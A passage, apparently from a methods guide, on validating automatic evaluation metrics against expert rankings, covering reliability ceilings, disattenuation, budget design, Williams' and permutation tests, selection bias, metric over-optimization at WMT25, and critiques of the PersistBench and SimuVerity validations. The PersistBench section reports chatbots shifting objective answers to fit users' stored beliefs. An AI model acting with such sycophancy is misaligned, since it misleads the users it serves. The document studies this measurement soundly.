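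The noise in the human ranking is harder to reduce. Deutsch and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 100 judged documents and compared the human rankings from each. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was about 0.8 to 0.85, which means that 9 to 12 of SummEval's 120 pairs of systems changed order. The improvement from adding documents was leveling off, so the researchers suggest training the judges better or improving their instructions. These redraws reused the same judgments, so they don't show how much the ranking would change with a new panel.

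Even a very large number of votes may not settle which model is best. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader of a Bradley–Terry ranking. Their program estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and fits the ranking again to check the result. These are some of the numbers of votes that were enough to swap first and second place:

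| Ranking | Judges | Votes removed | All votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | language model | 9 | 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Webdev Arena | people | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | people | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | language model | 40 | 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | people | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

The two top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena were versions of GPT-4. In each of the two removed votes, one of them had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such surprising losses have an unusually large effect on the fit.

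This is a worst-case test, and losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result means that the top two models were practically tied, not that the whole ranking is arbitrary. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more stable because it used experts and carefully designed questions. However, it also had only six models, and a wider gap between the top two would also make it more stable.

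A team can run the same check on its own study by removing one judgment at a time and recomputing the experts' ranking. In the example with models A to F, the experts' summed ranks for C and D differed by only one point. If a few judgments had gone differently and reversed C and D, the metric's agreement with the experts would not have been significant.

### The ceiling on the correlation

Reliability is the share of the variation between models' scores that reflects real differences and not noise. Write the metric's average for a model as $X = T + e$, where $T$ is the average it would get over unlimited items and $e$ is noise. The reliability is then

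$$R_X = \frac{\operatorname{var}(T)}{\operatorname{var}(X)}$$

and $R_Z$ is the same ratio for the human scores. If the two sets of errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, noise doesn't change the covariance between metric and humans on average. It does make both sets of scores more spread out, and the correlation divides the covariance by those spreads. This gives

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_X R_Z}$$

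With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the square root of their product is about 0.85. A metric that measured exactly what the experts judge would therefore have an observed correlation of about 0.85, not 1. The formula is for Pearson's r and is only a rough guide for Spearman's rho. With few models, an observed correlation can also exceed this ceiling by chance.

To estimate reliability, the team can split the items into two random halves, compute each model's average in each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. Because each half has only half the data, this correlation is too low for the full set. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects it:

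$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1)R_1}$$

Here $R_1$ is the reliability of the smaller set and $k$ is how many times larger the full set is. If the halves correlate at 0.67, the full set has a reliability of 2 × 0.67/1.67 = 0.80. By the same formula, raising the reliability to 0.9 would take 2.25 times as many items.

Splitting the items doesn't show how other judges would score the models, so a team with enough judges should split the judges too. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) did this for people's ratings of images, randomly dividing 25 participants into groups of 12 and 13 twenty times. It combined the average result with the reliability of the AI models' predictions to get a ceiling for the correlation between the ratings and the predictions.

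The ceiling on the correlation can be very low. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared AI judges with workers who had rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The workers' average scores for each occupation had a split-half reliability of just 0.093. Even a judge that perfectly matched the workers' true averages would correlate with the observed ones at only about 0.30, the square root of 0.093, so a low correlation there is weak evidence of a poor judge. But random noise can't explain a consistent difference in level. The AI judges rated between 3.0% and 97.9% of the answers acceptable, depending on the judge and its setup, while the workers accepted 61.1%.

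Noise in human judgments often explains little of a metric's error. Wei and Jia estimated how often metrics would still order pairs wrongly if researchers had unlimited human judgments and test items. On 1,324 pairs of translation systems, BLEU's error rate fell only from 14.1% to 12.7%. On SummEval, ROUGE's fell from 29.6% to 29.4%. The metrics' scores tended to be uncertain on the same pairs as the human judgments, so noise in the human ranking made right answers look wrong only slightly more often than it made wrong answers look right. A perfect metric would still seem wrong on about 5% of the pairs, so noise in the human ranking matters most when a metric is already good.

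### When correcting for noise misleads

Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling to estimate the true one, a correction that Charles Spearman introduced in 1904, can give an impossible value. For the team's metric, reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 would give 0.886/0.85 = 1.04, but a correlation cannot exceed 1.

Corrected correlations above 1 or below −1 are common when reliability is low or there is little data. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) corrected the correlation between two measures of how hard images are for a neural network, separately for 100 classes of images. In 70 classes, the result was above 1 or below −1.

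Reporting any value above 1 as 1 would hide the problem. Li and Ni instead correct only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divide by the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller. In simulations with 500 units and a reliability of 0.2, this more than halved the mean squared error. With 50 units it didn't help, and the rule led to no correction in 87% of runs. If all goes well, a validation's reliability will be above 0.2, but it usually has fewer than 50 models, so the reliability estimates will be rough.

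The correction also makes intervals too narrow if it treats the reliabilities as exactly known. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, gives an example with a correlation of 0.6 and two reliabilities of 0.5, all estimated from 100 people. The standard interval for the corrected correlation runs from 0.95 to 1. Allowing for uncertainty in the reliabilities lowers the bottom of the interval to 0.84.

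Errors that the metric and the experts share raise the correlation instead of lowering it. For example, if both score the same outputs, and the items happen to suit one model, both will overrate it. Dividing by the ceiling then inflates the correlation further. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that errors can push a correlation in either direction, and that Spearman's correction holds only when the errors are unrelated. In Li and Ni's simulation, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors raised the estimate by 0.15.

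One way to avoid shared luck is to take the human scores from one half of the items and the metric's scores from the other half. The formula must then use the reliabilities of scores based on half the items. Running the metric on a much larger test set has a similar effect, because the experts never saw most of its items.

A validation should report the uncorrected correlation first, with the estimated reliabilities beside it. Any corrected figure should normally correct only for noise in the human scores, because the metric's own noise will still be present when people use it. For example, an observed correlation of 0.70 with a human reliability of 0.8 becomes 0.78. Correcting for the metric's noise as well would give 0.82, which would overstate how well the metric performs in use.

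### Dividing the budget

Experts have limited time, which the team has to divide among models, items and judges. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, uses a standard formula from educational testing to compare such designs for AI judges, and the same arithmetic applies to people. In a slightly simplified form, the variance of the noise in a model's average is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judges}}}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{K}$$

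where $I$ is the number of items, $J$ the number of judges and $K$ the number of ratings per model. The first term reflects that models do better on some items than on others. The second reflects each judge's lasting taste for particular models, and the third covers everything else.

More items don't reduce the second term, so a single judge's taste limits reliability. On MT-Bench with its own scoring instructions, Anand found that a reliability of 0.75 took 77 items with one AI judge or 30 with two. With one judge, no number of items could reach 0.80. Asking the judges to compare each answer with a fixed baseline raised this limit to 0.986, though that test covered only 11 systems. The comparisons also introduced a position bias, as a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

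Not every judge needs to rate every item. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) simulated many studies from nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. For the same total number of ratings, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Several translators still took part, but they divided the documents among themselves. In the formula, this increases $I$ while keeping $J$ and $K$ the same.

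Each judge should rate all the models' outputs for an item, so that a harsh judge affects every model alike. Riley and colleagues found that this roughly doubled the stability of the English–German rankings compared with assigning outputs to judges without this rule.

Some research gives the opposite advice about repeated ratings. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that tests for a difference between two models can be more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 responses per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's habits across items raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on a second, which contained toxicity ratings. People often disagree about whether a comment is toxic, so a study may need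 many responses to learn how opinion is divided. A team that only wants to rank models by their average scores usually doesn't need that detail.

#### A worked comparison

Suppose a team can collect 600 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The estimated variance from a pilot is 0.09 for the real differences between models, 0.30 for the item term, 0.02 for the judge term and 0.60 for everything else. The metric's noise is negligible because it runs on a large test set, and its true correlation with the experts is 0.9. The table shows the correlation the team can expect to observe and the lower end of its 95% interval, using the formula from the previous section.

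| Models | Items | Judges | Human reliability | Expected correlation | Lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | −0.24 |
| 6 | 20 | 5, each rating every item | 0.78 | 0.80 | −0.21 |
| 6 | 100 | 5, sharing the items | 0.87 | 0.84 | −0.09 |
| 12 | 50 | 5, sharing the items | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 30 | 5, sharing the items | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 20 | 5, sharing the items | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
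| 60 | 10 | 5, sharing the items | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

For the fifth row, the noise variance is 0.30/30 + 0.02/5 + 0.60/30 = 0.034. The reliability is therefore 0.09/(0.09 + 0.034) = 0.73, and the expected correlation is 0.9 × √0.73 = 0.77.

With six models, sharing 100 items among five judges is clearly the best of the three designs, but its interval still includes zero. Even unlimited judgments of those six models would raise the interval's lower end only to 0.13. Using 20 models instead of 6 helps far more, although each model's average becomes noisier and the expected correlation falls. Using 30 adds almost no further benefit, and 60 is too many for this budget.

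Twenty models on 30 items is therefore a sensible choice if the team can find 20 models that aren't near-copies of each other. Each judge would rate all 20 models' outputs on six items, for a total of 120 outputs. The team should also reserve some ratings for a few items that all five judges see, because otherwise it can't measure how well they agree on single outputs.

The best split depends on the variances, so the pilot should have several judges rate the same outputs to estimate them. The estimates will be rough with only two or three judges. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of explanations for what individual neurons in a neural network respond to, used a test run to plan its crowdsourcing. It settled on 90 inputs per explanation with two raters each, at $0.004 per rating, or about $0.70 per explanation. With a better method of combining the ratings, one rater per input would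 have done almost as well.

If the experts rank whole models after using them for days, the team has no individual items to divide among them. It can only add models, which gives every expert more work, or add experts.

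## Comparing metrics and choosing one without fooling oneself

A new capability metric should agree with expert rankings better than simple baselines do, such as sorting the models by release date, size or score on an existing general index. Because models generally improve over time, sorting by release date alone can match an expert ranking fairly well, and a metric that does no better is unnecessary.

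Here is an invented example with eight models, arranged from the experts' best to their worst.

| Experts' rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Rho with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New metric | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 0.905 |
| Release date, newest first | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0.738 |
| Size, largest first | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 0.738 |

With eight models, a rank correlation of 0.738 is just high enough to be significant, so release date alone would have passed as a validated metric. The new metric beats both release date and size by 0.167, but the evidence that it is really better is much stronger for release date than for size.

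### Why the higher rho may not be better

All three correlations come from the same models and the same expert ranking, so their errors are linked. If the experts misjudged a model, every measure that ranked it correctly gets a lower correlation. Much of this shared error cancels out when the team compares two measures, and the remaining error depends on the models that the two measures rank differently.

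The metric and release date rank six models differently, and the metric's ranking is one place closer to the experts' on all six. The metric and size also rank six models differently, but the metric is closer to the experts on three, further away on two and equally far on one. Release date and size have the same correlation with the experts, so their correlations don't show this difference.

Separate confidence intervals don't show whether the metric beats the baselines either. By the formula used earlier, the metric's interval runs from 0.43 to 0.99, and each baseline's runs from −0.04 to 0.96. The metric could still be better even though these intervals overlap almost completely. Intervals that don't overlap can also mislead if they are too narrow. Graham and Liu examined the intervals WMT published for German–English metrics in 2015, based on 13 systems. Treating a gap between two of those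 intervals as proof of a difference would have produced 91 differences that a proper comparison did not find.

To choose between two metrics, the team has to test the difference between their correlations. It isn't enough to test each correlation against zero and prefer the metric whose correlation is significant. With six models, a rho of 0.886 is significant and one of 0.829 isn't, but a single extra swap of neighboring models can produce that gap. Graham and Baldwin point out that when one result is significant and another isn't, the difference between them may still not be significant.

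### Williams' test

The statistician Evan Williams published a suitable test in 1959. Graham and Baldwin proposed it for translation metrics in 2014, because papers on new metrics routinely reported a higher correlation than BLEU's without checking whether chance could explain the difference.

The test needs four numbers: each metric's correlation with the experts, $r_1$ and $r_2$, the correlation between the two metrics, $r_{12}$, and the number of models, $n$. It computes

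$$t = (r_1 - r_2)\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{12})}{2K\frac{n-1}{n-3} + \frac{(r_1+r_2)^2}{4}(1-r_{12})^3}}$$

$$K = 1 - r_1^2 - r_2^2 - r_{12}^2 + 2r_1r_2r_{12}$$

and compares the result with a t distribution with $n-3$ degrees of freedom. All else being equal, the more closely two metrics agree with each other, the smaller the difference the test can detect.

In the example, the metric's rho with release date is 0.929, which gives a $t$ of 3.02 and a one-sided p-value of 0.015. Its rho with size is only 0.667, so the same margin gives a $t$ of 1.12 and a p-value of 0.16. With these correlations, it would take 16 models to show at the 0.05 level that the metric is better than size.

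If a metric has to beat every baseline, each comparison can use the usual 0.05 threshold, since one lucky result won't be enough. This metric has beaten release date but not model size. Its ranking is also slightly closer to the order of release dates than to the experts' ranking, so it may still mostly measure how new a model is.

Williams' test assumes that the models are independent and that the three sets of scores have a joint normal distribution. It was designed for Pearson's r, so with ranks it is only approximate.

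Graham and Baldwin applied the Williams test to metrics from WMT 2012 in seven language pairs. Only 34% of the comparisons with BLEU showed a significant improvement, and no metric beat BLEU in all seven pairs. Even TerrorCat, which had the highest correlation for Spanish–English, was not significantly better than the next four metrics. Graham and Baldwin warn against ranking metrics by their number of significant wins, because the test is more sensitive when two metrics are similar. A metric that resembles many of its rivals can therefore win more often without being better.

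### Swapping the two metrics' scores

A permutation test avoids the normal distribution. If two metrics are equally good, it shouldn't matter which of them produced which score. The test therefore swaps scores at random and checks whether the real difference stands out:

1. Put both metrics on the same scale, by standardizing their scores or using ranks.
2. Compute each metric's correlation with the experts and subtract one from the other.
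3. For each model, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the two metrics' scores for that model.
4. Recompute both correlations from the swapped lists and subtract again.
5. Repeat this for every possible set of swaps, or for several thousand random ones. The p-value is the share of differences at least as large as the real one.

Eight models allow 256 sets of swaps, few enough to check them all:

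```
from itertools import product
import numpy as np

experts = np.arange(1, 9)
metric = np.array([1, 3, 2, 4, 7, 5, 6, 8])
date = np.array([2, 4, 1, 3, 8, 5, 6, 7])

def gap(x, y):
    return (np.corrcoef(x, experts)[0, 1]
            - np.corrcoef(y, experts)[0, 1])

observed = gap(metric, date)
gaps = []
for swap in product([False, True], repeat=8):
    s = np.array(swap)
    gaps.append(gap(np.where(s, date, metric),
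                    np.where(s, metric, date)))
p = np.mean(np.array(gaps) >= observed - 1e-9)   # 0.016
```

Two models have the same rank in both lists, so swapping their ranks between the lists changes nothing, which leaves 64 distinct outcomes. No other outcome favors the metric over release date as much as the real one does, so p is 1/64, or 0.016. In the comparison with size, 13 of 64 outcomes are at least as favorable to the metric as the real one, so p is 0.20. Both results are close to those from Williams' test.

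Deutsch and colleagues describe three ways to swap scores when the experts scored individual outputs: swapping all of a model's scores together, swapping all the scores for an item together, or tossing a separate coin for each output to decide whether to swap its scores. They recommend the third because it detected real differences most often.

To measure this, they made a metric that was certainly worse than ordinary ROUGE-1 by computing ROUGE-1 on a random share of each summary's words. They then counted how often each test detected that ordinary ROUGE-1 was better. Over 1,000 trials on SummEval, the test that swaps single outputs detected this most often. For correlations across whole systems, Williams' test and a bootstrap test almost never did.

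Williams' test probably failed because the correlations were low, at about 0.6. It found 81 significant differences in 231 comparisons of the WMT 2019 German–English metrics, whose correlations averaged 0.9, but only three when Deutsch and colleagues shifted those correlations down to an average of 0.6.

With many items, however, swapping single outputs brings each swapped metric close to the average of the two originals. The swapped differences shrink toward zero, so a small real difference will look significant no matter how few models there are. Such a result is good evidence about these models on new items, but weak evidence about new models. For a claim about new models, it's safer to swap whole models, although the test will then miss more real differences.

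Even with the more sensitive test, Deutsch and colleagues found that none of nine rival summarization metrics consistently beat all four ROUGE variants across three datasets. When the metrics were used to compare whole systems, only QAEval and BERTScore stood out on two of the datasets. On the third, REALSumm, the ROUGE variants did well, and the metric that beat most of the others, S3, uses ROUGE scores as inputs.

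### Trying many metrics and keeping the best

A team that tries enough useless metrics will eventually find one that matches the experts. With six models, 21 of the 720 possible orders have a rho of at least 0.829 with the experts' ranking, so a metric unrelated to quality reaches that level 2.9% of the time. If the team tries ten such metrics, all independent, the chance that at least one reaches it is 1 − 0.971¹⁰, or about 26%.

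| Unrelated metrics tried | At least one reaches 0.829 | At least one reaches 0.886 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2% |
| 5 | 14% | 8% |
| 10 | 26% | 15% |
| 20 | 45% | 29% |
| 50 | 77% | 57% |

In practice, candidate metrics are usually similar to each other, so testing ten of them gives fewer than ten independent chances of getting a high rho by luck. But choosing the metric with the highest rho also overstates its agreement with the experts when the metric does measure something. If ten metrics all have a true rho of 0.6 and their errors are independent, the best of them will typically show a rho of around 0.9 on six models.

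Tuning one metric after seeing the human ranking has the same effect as trying many metrics, though it may not feel like it. Every new prompt for an AI judge is another candidate metric. A team that removes "unsuitable" items while watching the correlation is also searching among many candidates, since there are over two million ways to drop five items out of 50.

Fitting weights to the expert ranking is even worse. If a metric is a weighted sum of five subscores and negative weights are allowed, some choice of weights will almost always reproduce any ranking of six models exactly, even a random one, so a rho of 1 from weights fitted this way is no evidence that the metric is valid.

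### Guarding against selection

The easiest protection is to freeze the metric before anyone sees the human ranking. The team saves the code, prompts, weights and item list, along with the exact version of any AI judge. The team can still fix a bug it finds later, as long as it discloses the change and reports the results from both versions.

Before comparing the rankings, the team should also write down its main coefficient, the threshold for success, the baselines and the rules for ties and outliers. A dated file that the team can't alter later is enough, and a public registry is better. This takes an hour or two and leaves the team less freedom in the analysis. The team can still report other coefficients, as long as it labels them as unplanned.

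If the team has to tune the metric on human rankings, it should keep some models aside for the final test. With 20 models, it could tune on 12 and test on 8. The final result would then be less precise, and a rho below 0.738 wouldn't be significant. With only six models, holding some out isn't practical, because a useless metric would match the experts' ranking of three held-out models perfectly one time in six. The team should hold out whole model families, so that it doesn't test the metric on near-copies of the models it tuned on. It can use the held-out models only once, because they become tuning data if it adjusts the metric after seeing the result and tests again.

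Repeating the validation on models released later is more convincing, because nobody could have tuned the metric to models that didn't exist yet. It also takes more time and money than the other remedies, because it requires new outputs, another round of expert judging and months of waiting. A team that expects to use its metric for years should plan for this from the start.

Finally, the team can correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction, which Deutsch and colleagues used, divides the significance threshold by that number. This makes real agreement harder to prove. With ten metrics, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.005, and on six models only a perfect match with the experts' ranking (p = 0.003) is significant. With 19 or more metrics, even a perfect match would not be significant.

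The Bonferroni correction is too strict when the candidate metrics resemble each other. A fairer method is to shuffle the experts' ranking many times, pick the best candidate for each shuffled ranking, and count how often it matches that ranking at least as well as the real winner matched the real one. Both corrections require a full count of everything the team tried, including the versions it threw away. After weeks of informal tuning, nobody can reconstruct that count, and only testing the chosen metric on new models or new expert judgments will help.

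### When tuning is legitimate

Exploratory tuning is a normal and necessary part of building a metric. It is a problem only when a team presents the tuned result as a validation. The team can tune as much as it likes on old human rankings or a pilot, as long as it tests the final version on rankings it did not use for tuning.

Researchers can also use artificial data to test a metric without a human ranking. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, had language models rewrite reference texts at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase to severe invention. A good metric should give lower scores to more damaged texts. To test whether this check can replace human judgments, Eigler and colleagues ranked metrics by how well their scores tracked the damage and compared that ranking with one based on human judgments of real outputs.

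For answers to questions in Czech and Slovak, the two rankings of metrics correlated at up to 0.96. For summaries, the correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on which model damaged the texts and how it was prompted. For English–Czech translation, it never exceeded 0.5. Damaged texts are therefore useful for rejecting broken prompts, and perhaps for more than that in question answering. They can't replace the final comparison with experts, partly because the errors a model makes on request may differ from those it makes by accident.

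### When developers optimize for the metric

A properly validated metric can still stop agreeing with experts later. It agreed with them because the features it measures correlated with quality in the models tested. Once developers train models to score well on the metric, they can improve those features without improving quality, so the old correlation is weak evidence that the metric ranks new models correctly.

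One such model can greatly reduce the correlation. In the example with models A to F, the metric's rho was 0.886. If D's developer trains D on the metric until it moves from fourth to first in the metric's ranking, while the experts still rank it fourth, rho falls to 0.54.

Something similar seems to have happened at WMT in 2025. Before the human evaluation, the organizers published an automatic ranking called AutoRank, which averaged five metrics for most languages. Two were AI judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, both using a judging prompt called GEMBA, and the other three were neural metrics trained on human ratings. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that developers had optimized some systems for these same metrics.

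*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) gives the final results. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in AutoRank for every language pair except one, but the human judges usually preferred other systems, most often Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table covers four language pairs where Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in AutoRank and compares it with the judges' favorite system in each. The human scores run from 0 to 100, and the places exclude the human reference translations.

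| Languages | Judges' favorite system | Its human score | Shy-hunyuan-MT's human score | Shy-hunyuan-MT's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | Algharb | 88.4 | 88.2 | 2nd |
| English–Icelandic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 | 63.2 | 4th |
| English–Japanese | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 | 79.9 | 7th |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 3.2 | joint 12th |

The likely reason is that its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, using rewards from a larger version of one of AutoRank's neural metrics and from the GEMBA prompt running on DeepSeek V3. AutoRank's metrics were therefore closely related to the rewards, though not identical, and averaging five metrics didn't prevent the problem. Kocmi and colleagues say only that the training may explain the gap, but they saw similar drops in other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or to choose among candidate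 translations.

The Arabic result is probably also due to systems tending to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, a mistake that such metrics can easily miss. Optimizing for the metrics exaggerated Shy-hunyuan-MT's quality, but it was still a good system for its size. It was the best entry in the category for small open models in ten language pairs.

For the 2026 round, WMT (2026) announced that it would not release preliminary automatic results and that people would judge all submitted systems except obviously broken ones. Most teams can't do that for every new model, but they can at least ask whether a model's developer used the metric, or a closely related one, in training, and leave such models out of the automatic ranking until experts have judged them.

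A team can also permanently continue a small amount of human judging and use it to correct the metric with the method Gao and colleagues propose. The corrected comparison between two models stays unbiased even if the metric no longer tracks quality, though the metric then saves less expert time.

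## Judging published validations

Papers about new benchmarks often report their human validation in a single paragraph with one or two correlations. The reader has to find out what those correlations compare, since a correlation of 0.9 can be calculated across eight models or across 30 outputs of a single model. Two papers illustrate the difference. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots misuse stored facts about their users. *SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on engineering design.

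| | PersistBench | SimuVerity |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the correlation | 8 models | 30 outputs from one agent |
| Judges | 6 annotators, 150 ratings in total | 2 engineering experts, each rating all 30 outputs |
| Hidden from the judges | Not described | The metric's scores |
| Correlation | 0.896 and 0.884 (signs reversed) | 0.94, or 0.88 without outputs that scored zero |
| 95% interval | 0.52 to 0.98 and 0.48 to 0.98 | 0.88 to 0.98, or 0.72 to 0.94 |
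| Level | Model | Item |

Zhang and colleagues published their intervals. Pulipaka and colleagues gave only p-values, so the PersistBench intervals here come from Fisher's method for Pearson's r, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3} = 0.447$ on the transformed scale.

### PersistBench: eight models and 150 ratings

PersistBench measures two faults in chatbots that remember their users. Leakage is when a chatbot brings up a stored fact that has nothing to do with the question, and sycophancy is when it changes an objective answer to fit the user's stored beliefs. The benchmark has 200 items for each fault. An AI judge, Kimi-K2-Thinking, scores answers from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counts as a failure. Each model answers every item three times and fails the item if any of the three answers fails.

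To check the resulting order of models, six annotators rated eight of the 18 models tested. A Bradley–Terry fit turned their ratings into Elo scores, which are higher for models people preferred. The correlations between these scores and the failure rates were −0.896 for leakage and −0.884 for sycophancy, negative because better models fail less often. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that the metric is "a reliable proxy for human judgment".

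That conclusion is too strong for a sample of eight models. Both correlations are clearly above zero once the sign is reversed, but the true values could be as low as about 0.5.

The paper reports $r$ = 0.896 without saying which correlation coefficient it is. Spearman's rho on eight models without ties can be 0.881 or 0.905 but nothing in between, so the value is almost certainly Pearson's. Pearson's coefficient depends on the gaps between models' scores, but Pulipaka and colleagues warn that 150 ratings are too few to estimate those gaps and that readers should use the Elo scores only for their order. A rank correlation would have been more consistent with this warning because it ignores the gaps.

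The warning is sound. If the annotators divided their ratings evenly between the two faults, and each rating compared two models, then each model was in about 19 comparisons per fault, and its win rate has a standard error of up to 12 percentage points.

The sycophancy result may also depend heavily on one model. GPT-5.2 failed 59% of the sycophancy items, while the next best of the 18 models failed 82%. GPT-5.2 also had the highest Elo score, so it could account for much of the 0.884 correlation, just as two very bad systems accounted for YiSi-2's high correlation in the translation data. Grok 4 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B both failed every item, so the metric can't separate them. Recomputing the correlation without GPT-5.2 would show how much the other seven models contribute.

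The leakage rates are better spread, from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for the Qwen model. But five of the 18 models have rates between 56.5% and 61.5%, and a correlation across the full range gives little reason to trust the order of those five.

The description of the human study doesn't mention hiding the models' names or identify the annotators. All six of the paper's authors annotated samples for the project, so they may have been the study's six annotators. If so, they could have known how each model had scored before they rated it. A sentence on who the annotators were and what they could see would have answered both questions.

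#### The order and the level

A correlation between failure rates and Elo scores can't show whether the failure rates are right. If the AI judge were too strict with every model by the same amount, the correlation would stay the same. Pulipaka and colleagues separately checked the judge's scores on individual answers. One annotator scored 52 answers from the leakage test and found 20 failures. The judge found 25, and the annotator agreed with 17 of them. On 50 sycophancy answers, the annotator found 31 failures and the judge found 30.

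The published leakage rates may therefore be somewhat too high, especially since a false alarm on any one of three answers is enough to fail an item. The sample is also small, and a single annotator isn't a firm standard. On a similar set of answers, human evaluators agreed with each other only moderately, with an average weighted kappa of 0.59 (a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more). The judge's kappa with the annotator was 0.63, so it seems to be about as good as another person at scoring single answers. That makes it useful, but a headline figure such as "a median failure rate of 53%" is still approximate.

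In PersistBench's validation, the metric's results broadly matched the preferences of six annotators across eight widely differing models. This doesn't show that the metric can order similar models, or that experts outside the project would agree.

### SimuVerity: 30 outputs from one agent

SimuVerity uses Simulink, a program in which engineers build and simulate systems such as motors or aircraft as block diagrams. Engineers call each diagram a "model", so the "30 candidate models" in SimuVerity's correlation are diagrams, not AI models. The same AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, built all 30, so this is an item-level correlation.

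The metric first checks whether the agent delivered a diagram, whether it runs, and whether it has the required parts and connections. A submission that fails any check scores zero. The others are tested under simulated operating conditions and receive a score from 0 to 100 that combines up to six qualities, such as accuracy and robustness.

Zhang and colleagues designed the expert check carefully. They picked eight outputs with high scores, five with medium scores, five with low scores, and twelve with scores of zero. Two experts who had not helped design the metric rated each output from 1 to 5 without seeing its score or conferring. The experts' ratings matched on 21 of the 30 outputs and differed by one point on seven more.

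Including twelve zeros makes the test easier, since a diagram that doesn't meet the basic requirements is usually easy to tell from one that works well. Zeros were also more common in the sample than in the whole run, where 27 of the agent's 101 outputs scored zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation on the other 18 outputs and got a rho of 0.88, which is the more informative figure. The formula used earlier for rho gives an interval of 0.65 to 0.96, a little wider than the published one, but even 0.65 would be respectable for single outputs.

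The metric's correlation of 0.94 with the experts' average ratings on all 30 outputs is also close to the highest that two experts' ratings allow. The two experts' ratings correlated at 0.87, so by the Spearman–Brown formula their average has a reliability of about 0.93. Even a perfect metric would correlate with that average at only about 0.96.

Some of this agreement may come from shared evidence. The experts looked at the simulation results as well as the diagram and the task, and the metric's score is also based on simulation results. If the simulations left out an important operating condition, the experts and the metric could both have overrated the same design.

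The experts also rated only whether a design met its engineering requirements. Experts who inspected the layouts of the 31 outputs that scored at least 70 found eight severely disordered, with overlapping blocks or hard-to-trace lines. Experts asked which designs they would rather maintain might therefore have agreed less with the metric.

#### What a small sample of outputs leaves open

The full study has 1,818 attempts, from six agents that each tried 101 tasks three times. The experts rated 30 of these attempts, or 1.7%. A small random sample can be enough when one scoring rule applies to every output, but for SimuVerity, engineers wrote separate tests, thresholds and weights for each task. The 30 outputs came from different tasks, so the experts checked one output under each of 30 scoring rules and none under the other 71. The high correlation suggests that the engineers generally write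 good rules, but a particular rule could still be wrong.

Every output comes from a different task, so the correlation never compares two solutions to the same problem. It shows that the metric and the experts agree about which tasks Opus 4.8 did well on. They might agree more or less about which of two designs for the same motor is better.

The study says even less about the ranking of the agents. The metric could be fair to Opus 4.8 and still too harsh on another agent whose designs take an unusual form. Here are the overall scores of the top two agents under three ways of combining the qualities into one score:

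| Rule | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted geometric mean (the official rule) | 42.86 | 41.72 |
| Arithmetic mean | 50.34 | 50.65 |
| Lowest quality only | 25.38 | 26.48 |

Opus 4.8 ranks first under the official rule, and GPT-5.5 ranks first under the other two. Under the official rule, the 95% interval for the gap between them runs from −5.80 to 7.68, and Zhang and colleagues place both agents in the same tier rather than claim a real difference. They computed the interval by resampling the tasks, so it accounts for uncertainty from the choice of similar tasks but not for errors in the metric.

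With the same expert time, the researchers could have collected ratings of all six agents' outputs on five tasks. Five tasks are too few for a reliable ranking, and the weakest agents would mostly have scored zero. But the sample could have shown whether the metric scores some agents more strictly than the experts do. The perovskite study described earlier did compare systems, with names and scores hidden, but only four of them.

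### Composite capability indices

A composite index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Journalists and policymakers use these scores to say which model is ahead, so it matters whether experts would agree with the scores.

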